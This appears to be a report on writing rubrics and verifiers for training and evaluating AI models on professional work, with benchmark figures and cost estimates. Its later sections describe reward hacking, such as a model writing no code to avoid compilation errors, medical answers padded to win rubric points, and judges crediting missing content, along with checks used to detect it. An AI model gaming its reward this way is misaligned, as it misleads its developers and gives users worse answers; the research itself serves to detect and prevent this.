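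So software is only a partial exception. A program can run the tests, but people wrote them during their ordinary work, at no cost to the AI developers. Work in other professions produces similar material, such as marked-up contracts, but a firm should expect to discard or repair most of it too.

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro also compared people with models as reviewers. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks among the 731, while teams of five engineers found 249. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Missing checks may be harder for a model to notice than faulty ones, and model-written rubrics have a similar weakness.

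### What lawyers put into Harvey's benchmark

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark shows how much a written specification of legal work can contain. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that the company started with real matters handled by practising lawyers in 24 areas of law and divided them into the jobs a partner would give a junior lawyer. Software for generating documents and scenarios helped Harvey reach about 1,250 tasks, and experts wrote the criteria.

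One task involves the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The model has to find every contract clause that takes effect when the company changes hands, assess the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The files include eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal problems hidden in the files. Each problem has four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. One criterion requires the memo to report that one licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Another requires it to reconcile definitions of "change of control" that differ between contracts.

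A model can write many such criteria once it has a list of the nine problems to look for. The legal judgement is in choosing the problems, rating their severity and deciding what the client should do about them.

Harvey ranks models by all-pass rate because one missed risk could change the price of a deal. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard the testing company updated on 19 November, reports results on 120 held-out tasks. Two LLM judges grade each attempt, and the scores are averages of their results.

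| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Wonder | 96.0% | 23.8% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

The all-pass rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model, was 11.7%. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) had reported a best all-pass rate of 14.2%, from a model that met 93.6% of criteria. That evaluation used different software and a different judge, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but both show the same wide gap between the share of criteria met and the all-pass rate.

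Much of the gap between criteria met and tasks completed arises because a model must meet every criterion to complete a task. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each of sixty criteria, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete only about 10% of tasks. The leading model completed 27%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of the tasks. This helps a firm, which can look for the kinds of work where the model rarely makes mistakes and have lawyers check the rest more closely.

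The all-pass rate also counts a task as failed if the response misses any criterion, including one about formatting. But a memo with a formatting error isn't as bad as one that misses a risk to the deal. The deal-team lawyer needs to know which criterion failed, and neither percentage shows that.

Mistakes in the rubric also matter more under this kind of scoring. Before the latest run, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the held-out tasks because no model could have met them. If those tasks have about sixty criteria each, as the public ones do, the removed criteria were about one in 400. But each made its task impossible to complete, so together they could have blocked up to 14% of the 120 tasks.

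### Expert and model rubrics compared

In the clearest direct comparison, LLM judges agreed with human choices far more often when people wrote the criteria. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, such as chat, coding and science questions, for which people had already chosen the better answer. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. An LLM judge then chose between the answers, once with criteria it had written and once with the annotators' criteria. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human choice 58.0% of the time with its own criteria and 85.3% with the human criteria. The gain was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven models tested.

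The models' criteria were often irrelevant. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people had written. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones, so Foody's guess of half may have been too favorable to the models. A criterion that differs from the human ones isn't necessarily wrong, but some of the differences reversed which answer was judged better. When a user asked for a program that would convert every possible database query from one language to another, people wanted the answer to state that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular programming tools, and an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything scored higher under it.

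The test exaggerates the difference for ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer looked more polished. Stronger models have also come out since. But using more computation with the same model didn't help much, since Gemini's accuracy stayed almost unchanged with 32 rubrics instead of four, and with repeated revision.

*Rubricon*, from the data vendor Handshake AI, tested a more careful method on professional questions. Its system drafts five rubrics with GPT-5.1, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, and then searches for missing criteria. Handshake used each finished rubric to rank answers from eight models and compared that ranking with the one from an expert's rubric. The average correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation) was 0.52 for law and finance questions, 0.42 for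 finance, consulting and physics, and 0.39 for both medicine and consumer advice. For the law and finance questions, the system had also received the experts' step-by-step reasoning, so a model may weigh points differently from an expert even when it has the expert's notes.

Despite these modest correlations, a small open-weight model trained on *Rubricon*'s medical rubrics improved its score under physicians' rubrics by 20.5%. Handshake still recommends that experts review every generated rubric. It has a commercial reason to say so, but its own figures support the advice.

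Showing a model experts' rubrics may improve the style of its own rubrics more than the substance. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves human-written rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model. The model's rubrics shared more wording with the experts' rubrics than those from other methods did, but an LLM judge that compared their meaning rated them lower.

Models write much better rubrics when the source material contains the standard. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) studied software that turns a recorded medical appointment into notes. Two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each of 823 cases, OpenAI's o3 wrote a third, and all three ranked the same ten notes. Kendall's tau measured their agreement as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With early versions of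 the software, the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with the model's. With later versions, agreement was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and the model.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because by then the median note scored about 95% and at least a quarter scored 100%, which left few differences for the rubrics to rank. Every rubric also had to include two prescribed criteria, on completeness and repetition, and the median clinician's rubric had only five criteria. The result still provides a fairer standard for judging model rubrics. A tau of 0.4 means that, ignoring ties, two rubrics put 70% of pairs of notes in the same order. If two clinicians who have read the same transcript agree no more than that, a model shouldn't have to match either of them perfectly.

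Generated criteria also do well in open-ended writing. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model trained to write rubrics guided other models in revising their drafts. Drafts revised by the newest model tested scored 0.864 with the generated rubrics, against 0.838 with criteria that people had curated. Many people share a standard for good prose and have written about it at length, which isn't true of a company's limit on supplier liability.

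### When the system beats the expert's answer

Thomson Reuters found that attorneys preferred its system's answer to the expert's on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the argument that professional work still needs specifications written by people. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes the test. Lawyers with experience of the work wrote the tasks, which would take a lawyer six hours each on average. The system finished each one in less than eight minutes. In one task, written by a former antitrust partner at Kirkland & Ellis, a client has received an antitrust complaint and wants a memo on the claims and possible defences.

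The finding is evidence against treating an expert's answer as the limit of what a model can learn. An expert who spends six hours on a memo will leave things out, and a rubric based only on that memo will omit them too.

However, attorneys also decided which answer was better. They judged whether it was correct, complete, readable and fit for professional use, and they could recognise when a memo was better than a colleague's. The result therefore shows that people no longer have to write the best answer, but not that they can stop deciding what makes an answer good. Writing those standards down as criteria and applying them to each attempt are also separate jobs, and the evidence differs for each.

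### Applying the criteria

Models already apply written criteria about as consistently as experts do. The best evidence in law and finance is from *PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at the data vendor Scale AI (2025). For this set, 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria and 1,100 questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. HealthBench is a larger set for medicine made in the same way, with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

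Each *PRBench* question has 10 to 30 criteria. An expert places each criterion on one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then chooses a weight between −10 and 10 within that level. This reduces arbitrary differences between experts' weights. A second expert edits the rubric, and a program checks that the criteria are objective and make sense on their own.

To test the judging, two experts and several language models marked the same answers to 101 of the tasks. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

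kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589, which corresponds to agreement on about 79% of verdicts if chance would produce agreement half the time. Among the model judges, the average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other, and much stronger models are now available.

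That level of agreement is good enough for averages over many tasks but poor for all-pass scoring. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a flawless memo with sixty criteria would pass all of them only about 55% of the time. A firm that wants to rely on an all-pass rate should have a lawyer check the memos that failed by one or two criteria, because many of those failures may be the judge's errors.

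Even with human-written criteria, the judges tested by Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong answer at least 15% of the time. In some cases, a judge identified that an answer broke an essential requirement but still chose it because the explanation was better. Marking each criterion separately and having a program add up the points prevents this particular error.

### Writing the criteria down

Experts often know which answer is better but still fail to write a rubric that scores it higher. Shah and colleagues had each clinician choose the best and worst of several notes before writing criteria. A rubric passed only if each of the best note's three scores was higher than all of the worst note's. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 (53%) passed. Some of the failures may have been early drafts, but separating the best note from the worst is an easy test, so having an expert write a rubric doesn't guarantee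 that it works.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the investment company Vanguard, requires a similar check before training. The team trains a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts first grade about 100 rewritten questions and explain their grades. The team turns the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the new question keeps the original meaning and the important names. It then compares the judge's scores with expert grades it held back. Training goes ahead only if the scores separate strong rewrites from weak ones and put them in the order the experts prefer.

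The gain from the rubric was small but consistent. Without any rewriting, the search engine placed a document with the answer among its first three results 71.9% of the time. Training with a reward based only on search results left that figure unchanged. Adding the experts' rubric raised it to 74.0%, and the rubric's exact weight made little difference. Two LLM judges not used in training also scored the final answers slightly higher.

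The experiment used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters and public general-knowledge questions, not Vanguard's documents. It also didn't test a rubric written by a model, so it can't show that the gain required experts. The procedure is the most useful part for a firm, which could use it with about 100 graded examples to reject a bad rubric before paying for training, whether a person or a model wrote the rubric.

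The same check would have exposed the fault in the contract-review rubric, which gave the same score to the memo that found the low liability cap and to one that missed it.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, a data vendor whose experts write rubrics, describes a stricter test for each criterion. The expert marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. A criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration failed because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The expert had to explain that alliteration meant the deliberate repetition of stressed opening sounds.

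Surge also has its experts read several answers and restate what the user wanted before writing any criteria. For example, if someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish, a literal rubric would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. Training on about 900 tasks made this way raised a four-billion-parameter model's criterion pass rate on held-out tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. Mehta and colleagues also report a larger gain on an outside test than an earlier project achieved with generated rubrics, but they call the comparison only suggestive because the two projects used different models and training methods.

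None of these checks requires the expert to write the first draft. A model can turn a lawyer's explanation into criteria, edit the sample answers and run the judge, leaving the lawyer to look for what is missing. Foody himself says an AI assistant makes Mercor's experts much more efficient at writing tasks and verifiers.

### Deciding what counts as good

Experts agree more readily on criteria that are already written than on which criteria to write. Independent experts who reviewed the *PRBench* criteria accepted 93.9% of them, but the clinicians who wrote separate rubrics for the same appointment often ranked the notes differently. An expert can find a colleague's criterion reasonable but give it less weight, or not have thought to include it. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that there is one professional standard for a model to discover.

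Someone has to choose between reasonable standards, and that choice can serve the chooser's interests. LawNext makes this point about Harvey's benchmark, for which a company that sells legal AI decided what counts as good legal work, in consultation with its research partners. That doesn't make the benchmark unreliable, but a legal department may want shorter memos, tolerate more risk from a supplier it can't replace, or care little about a formatting rule that, if broken, fails a task on the leaderboard.

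People still need to decide which policies go into a specification, and better models won't change that. A future model may know more contract law than a company's whole legal department and propose a more sensible liability policy than the current one. The company would still have to adopt that policy before a verifier could fairly grade a memo against it, because the company bears the loss if a supplier fails.

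Writing the specifications need not take a person long. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only two randomly chosen human criteria for each request, it picked the better answer 75.4% of the time, a gain nearly two-thirds as large as the one from the full human rubrics. Those requests were much shorter than a contract review, so a lawyer would probably need to write more than two criteria. But the lawyer could name the faults that matter in each agreement and say how serious they are, then let the model draft the other fifty criteria.

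## Whether verifiers stay accurate once a model trains against them

Lin Qiao of Fireworks told a Sequoia Capital audience about a model that had to write code with as few compilation errors as possible. It wrote no code, so there were no errors. The verifier counted the errors correctly but didn't check whether there was any code to compile.

Such a verifier can work well enough as a test, because a model that hasn't trained against it will normally try to write a program. In training, the model makes thousands of attempts, and each update makes those that scored above their group's average more likely, whatever the reason for the score. Suppose the judge in the contract example gives an undeserved point to one memo in fifty because of a stock phrase. That hardly affects the average when the department compares two models. In training, however, the memo with the phrase scores higher than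 equally good memos in its group, so the phrase becomes more common, and eventually most memos may contain it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

A verifier's random errors help good and bad answers alike and mostly cancel out over many tasks. A bias, such as a preference for long answers, rewards the same feature every time, so the model can raise its score by producing more of that feature.

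Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than the number. In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, close to the 76% it reached with correct verdicts. In another, the checker had a single flaw: it accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 86% when the checker had no flaw. Random errors can also do harm, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong. So a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of verdicts could be safe to train against or useless, depending on whether the model can learn to trigger the other 10%.

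### Points for adding material

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this in medicine by training a model with a strong judge. Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model was more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding something, probably because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

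*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) examines how points for individual criteria are combined into a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, a separate one for each of four domains. In training, the model wrote eight answers to each question, an LLM judge marked each answer on every criterion, and the reward was the usual weighted sum of those marks. An LLM judge from another company then scored answers to 200 different questions per domain for appropriateness, meaning whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the smaller models' results, out of 100.

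| Domain | Before training | Change with the usual sum | Change with the proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The medical model's HealthBench score, which most developers would report, rose by more than five points during the same training, while its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

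To find the cause, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of rewording an answer. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. The model could therefore gain more by mentioning extra items than by getting the main decision right.

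Naming an item added 2.4 points in dialogue but had no measurable effect in science or writing. The science criteria required things like derivations, so a name wasn't enough, but the model could still gain by adding correct material that nobody had requested. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest the model may work extra material into a story or essay instead of adding it at the end.

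The fix sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one part of the job, and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Each group has a condition that cancels its points, such as advice that delays urgent care. On a larger test that used physicians' own criteria, the medical model scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after ordinary training and 36.8 with the fix, which recovers a little over a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter or changing the weights recovered almost none of it.

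Adding one fixed criterion to every rubric was simpler and worked nearly as well. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It raised the score from 26.0 to 34.2 on its own, and to 43.1 when combined with the fix, without making the answers less complete. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it closely resembles what the test measures, but a firm could add such a criterion in an afternoon.

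Legal rubrics often divide into groups, as Harvey's do by legal problem, but a group can be too broad. If the legal department put all three contract faults in one group, none of the four memos would earn that group's eight points. Rollout 2, which found the most serious fault, would score zero, below the memo that found nothing.

The evidence of harm is strongest in medicine. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained medical model. They disagreed sharply about science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. Some of the drops in the table therefore reflect strict scoring of unrequested detail. Contract review is probably more like medicine, because its rubrics also mainly list points to mention, and missing one point can outweigh getting all the others right.

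The same experiment also weakens the case for reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate published example answers scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, above the untrained model, and matched the model trained with the fix on HealthBench. Its scores fell on tests of medical and scientific knowledge. Even so, a firm that has good example answers should try imitation first.

### Credit for missing content

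Fan and Yoon studied judges that mark a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it. In one case, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to include a question about where the patient lives. The response includes only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

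To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each, one with everything the criterion required removed and one with only the general statements removed. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the copies without the required content, compared with 93.1% of the copies without the general statements. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%.

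One scoring mistake can change what the model learns. Suppose rollout 3 in the contract example advises the company to check that all schedules are attached, and the judge wrongly credits it with reporting that the data-protection schedule is missing. Rollout 3's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the same as the best memo's, and the group's mean rises from 0.4 to 0.45. Rollout 2 is now below the mean, with an advantage of −0.3 instead of zero. Training then makes the model less likely to write a memo like rollout 2, which found the liability cap, because the judge misread rollout 3.

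As a remedy, Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and they count only the lowest. A small second model also tries to answer factual questions using only the trained model's answer, which tests whether that answer contains the facts. Without the evidence checks, scores fell by 1.2 points on HealthBench's hard questions and 2.6 on a dental test.

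Fan and Yoon's system revised the rubric during training and had changed 45% of the HealthBench criteria by the end. When they trained a new model with the finished rubric from the start, it scored 9.0 on the hard questions, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 13.0 for the full method. They ran each version once, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the result suggests that a rubric revised for one model's mistakes may be much less useful for training another.

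*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted more than 53,000 cases of wrongly given credit into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge treated something implied or absent as stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. A firm can avoid many errors of the first kind by putting one requirement in each criterion. Grouping criteria could bring these errors back if the judge gives a single verdict on each group, as it did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It would be safer to have the judge mark each criterion separately and a program check whether the whole group passes.

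A stronger judge helps a lot. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that a firm can run privately, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Before training, the two judges' agreement with the stronger models on medical criteria had differed by only nine percentage points (83% for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for GPT-OSS-120B).

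### Testing a verifier before training

The most direct test of a rubric is to compare its scores with people's rankings of the same rollouts. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that a rubric should rank a hundred rollouts in the same order as people would, and Mercor's review of ten sample rollouts tests this on a small scale. Mercor also sometimes collects people's choices between pairs of answers to test the automatic judge.

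Benchmark builders use similar checks. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, requires each rubric to distinguish a professional's document from deliberately weakened versions. Two evaluators then score the same document independently, and the team rewrites or removes any criteria they disagree on. A legal department could run the first check with an old memo and a copy from which a lawyer has removed the most important finding.

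In blind solving, a second expert who hasn't seen the reference answer does the work using only the instruction and files, which tests the task as well as the rubric. For *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Mercor had independent experts solve 20 tasks this way. In one, the expert's answer disagreed with the reference on 3 of 19 criteria, and Mercor sent the task back for revision. One fault in 20 is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as about 25%. The larger check by Vidgen and colleagues found a fault rate of about one in ten.

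Even carefully written criteria need a lot of editing. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria. They recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges or splits, about one for every eight criteria. A separate review followed, but the team then changed some tasks and rubrics without another human review.

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubrics before training, because most other remedies act during training and leave the rubrics' faults in place. This is sound advice for faults that reviewers can foresee. But the experts who checked the first APEX-Agents benchmark missed that it gave credit for hedged answers, and Mercor found this only months later.

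### Checks during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* that a firm watching only the training score could miss a decline in a stronger judge's score. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and, every 20 steps, had two judges grade its answers to a separate set of questions. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger model from another company. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Greater strictness would explain lower scores throughout, but not a decline while the training judge's scores rose.

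The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word, so Yang and colleagues used it only for these checks. A firm can also reserve a stronger judge for checks and keep the version of the model from before the decline. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that the model couldn't always gain by exploiting the same criterion. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Late in training, the stronger judge gave scores up to 3 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science than it did without the change.

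Open weights allow another check that needs no second judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes collecting the model's answers when it is given the rubric, then comparing how probable the model makes those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training score was still rising.

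Harvey chose Kimi 2.6 as Tenet's judge after comparing several candidates with larger models. Harvey also has near-ties graded again, which reduces random error but not bias, since a judge that scores a stock phrase too highly will probably do so the second time. Harvey then tested the finished model on outside benchmarks with other judges, and Mercor ran one of these tests on 100 tasks that Harvey never saw. Tenet's improvement on APEX-Agents, under Mercor's own grading method, is good evidence that it hadn't just learned to score well with Kimi 2.6.

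Judges from different companies still share many blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much independent judgement as two. They also cite an experiment in which researchers put eight biases into a judge. Models learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A short trial run can therefore miss a serious fault in the verifier. Someone who knows the work has to keep reading the answers, particularly those with the highest scores.

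Most of this research used models with at most 32 billion parameters and short answers to medical, scientific or mathematical questions. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for long tasks in which a model works with files and tools. A legal department's model won't necessarily deteriorate at step 240, but the department has no good reason to expect its rubric to stay accurate when the model trains against it.

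### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A model learns nothing from an accurate verifier if every attempt gets the same score. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want the model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become possible as the model improves. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the firm might replace that task with a harder one. Foody's rule is that the model should fail on its first attempt but succeed once or twice in 16 attempts.

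Larger groups make it possible to use tasks with lower pass rates. If a model passes a task 2.5% of the time, a group of 64 rollouts has an 80% chance of including a success, but a group of eight, the size Harvey used, has an 18% chance. Harvey reduced this problem by giving partial credit. A task with a 70% pass rate produces groups with both successes and failures as often as one with a 30% pass rate, so the reason to replace it is presumably that the model has less left to learn from it.

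One founder told Barber and Denain that a task the model never passes is acceptable only if a second person has solved it blind. Reviewers have found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench by checking the ones that models kept failing.

Hard tasks also leave more room for reward hacking, because an undeserved success stands out when few honest attempts succeed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which flaw in a judge a small model would exploit first from how often the untrained model produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They saw exploitation only on hard problems. A lawyer's time is therefore best spent on hard tasks where the model has just begun to score well.

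### Expert time after the first draft

Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Some faults appear only when the model has learned to exploit them, weeks after an in-house project's lawyers have written the criteria or a vendor has delivered. A firm can easily leave this checking out of its plan if it assumes that the lawyers or the vendor will be finished by then.

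The legal department could have a lawyer read the two highest-scoring memos on each of 25 tasks before training and at three points during it. That makes 200 memos, or about 50 hours at 15 minutes each, not counting time spent correcting the rubric's criteria. The lawyer should first read each memo without the rubric and judge whether it is fit to send, because a reader who starts with the rubric may miss the problems it leaves out. After a correction, someone has to check the changed criteria and measure the tasks' difficulty again.

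A firm buying an evaluation set needs a contract that covers repairs to the verifier after training has started, as well as faults found on delivery. To make those repairs, the vendor will probably need to see some of the model's attempts at the tasks, so the firm must either share them or have its own staff do the work. If neither the vendor nor the firm's experts will be available once training starts, the firm should use the set for testing and postpone the training.

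## What a set of tasks and verifiers costs

A firm that trains a model on its own tasks pays for experts' hours, the environment, quality control, judge calls and computing. If it buys the tasks, it also pays the vendor's margin. A firm that only wants to measure models needs fewer tasks and no training, and may spend less than a tenth as much.

### Current prices

Most published prices come from people who sell tasks, though Barber and Denain, who published their figures in January 2026, also interviewed buyers. Brendan Foody gave Mercor's prices to a Sequoia Capital audience in mid-2026. The price of a simple copy of a website comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain repeat that figure, so it has only one source.

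Computing prices are easier to find because cloud companies publish them. Harvey trained Tenet on Nvidia's B300 processors, which Nebius lists at $9.50 an hour in *AI Cloud pricing*. That price applies from 1 October 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

| Item | Price | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, January 2026 |
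| One task, Mercor's full range | $50 to $10,000 | Foody at Sequoia Capital, mid-2026 |
| One legal task with its environment | $2,000 | Foody at Sequoia Capital, mid-2026 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain, January 2026 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the shared price | Barber and Denain, January 2026 |
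| One B300 processor for one hour | $9.50 | Nebius, October 2026 |

Task prices vary so much mainly because the amount of work varies. Foody says some of Mercor's tasks take a person a few hours and others up to a month. Legal tasks are at the top of the usual price range. One researcher told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy 150 to 250 legal tasks at Mercor's price.

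The premium for exclusive rights suggests that vendors expect to sell a shared task four or five times. If the $2,000 legal task is exclusive and the same ratio applies, a shared version would cost $400 to $500. That would be a large saving for a firm that needs to train its model on general legal work and can write tasks about its own policies itself.

### Experts' hours

In Foody's example, a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs Mercor $1,500 before any margin. Ten hours is realistic for a long professional task, and may be low. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes 80 tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, most of which call for a report of several pages. An expert spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, not counting reviewers' time, writing the request and 15 to 60 criteria, then marking three models' answers. Wang and colleagues didn't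 allow the experts to use language models, which probably slowed the work, and often paid them more per hour than they would earn in their professions.

The work goes much faster when the case already exists. In the study by Shah and colleagues, clinicians writing rubrics for recorded appointments took 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. Their rubrics were short, and they could take the facts from the transcript. This suggests most of the ten hours goes into inventing a legal matter, producing its documents and working out the answer. A legal department that uses its own contracts can skip much of that work.

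OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for the same appointments at about two cents each, so nearly all the cost of a generated rubric is for an expert's time checking it. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics for the main areas of an audit, and a model wrote the rest in the same form. Certified accountants then revised the rubrics after testing them on several models' answers. Auditors spent a little over 1,100 hours on the whole benchmark, including the reference answers. That time would cost about $165,000 at Mercor's example rate.

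Hourly rates vary as much as hours do. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations in China, paid $15 an hour to reviewers with master's degrees in law and $7 to undergraduates who drafted questions. The reviewers' rate is a tenth of Mercor's, but it is of little use to a firm whose contracts fall under English or New York law.

Experts' availability can limit a project more than their pay does. Shah and colleagues' 20 clinicians worked 919 hours over five months, or about 46 hours each. Writing 1,750 legal tasks at ten hours each takes 17,500 hours, which is about ten lawyers working full-time for a year, or 380 lawyers working 46 hours each, as the clinicians did.

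### The environment

The cost of an environment has two parts, the software and the files. Kourabi and Patel report that vendors hire overseas developers to copy websites, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. The buyer pays once for each copy and can reuse it for later models.

The cost per task therefore depends on how many tasks share the software. A $300,000 copy of a contract system adds about $170 per task to a set of 1,750 tasks, but $1,500 per task to a set of 200, which would double the smaller set's cost. Giving the model a folder of documents and a few simple tools makes more sense for a small set. Harvey did this even for Tenet's training, where the model searched and read files and saved its finished documents to disk.

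The files for a set of tasks can cost more than the software. Vidgen and colleagues report that, for the original APEX-Agents benchmark, a team of professionals worked for five to ten days on each simulated project, which supplied 14.5 tasks on average. A team of four working eight-hour days for 7.5 days would spend 240 hours, or $36,000 at $150 an hour. That is about $2,500 per task before anyone has written a task, which is more than Mercor now charges for a finished legal task. The team size is a guess, but even half that cost would explain why Mercor's lawyers now write an outline and let models produce much of the content.

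### Quality control

Checking takes a large share of the total time. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark in which models translate data-science code, reports 1.5 hours to write a project-level task and another hour to verify it, compared with 20 and 15 minutes for shorter tasks. Verification therefore took at least 40% of the time, even though a program can run the code. The whole benchmark took about 1,400 hours, at $24 an hour.

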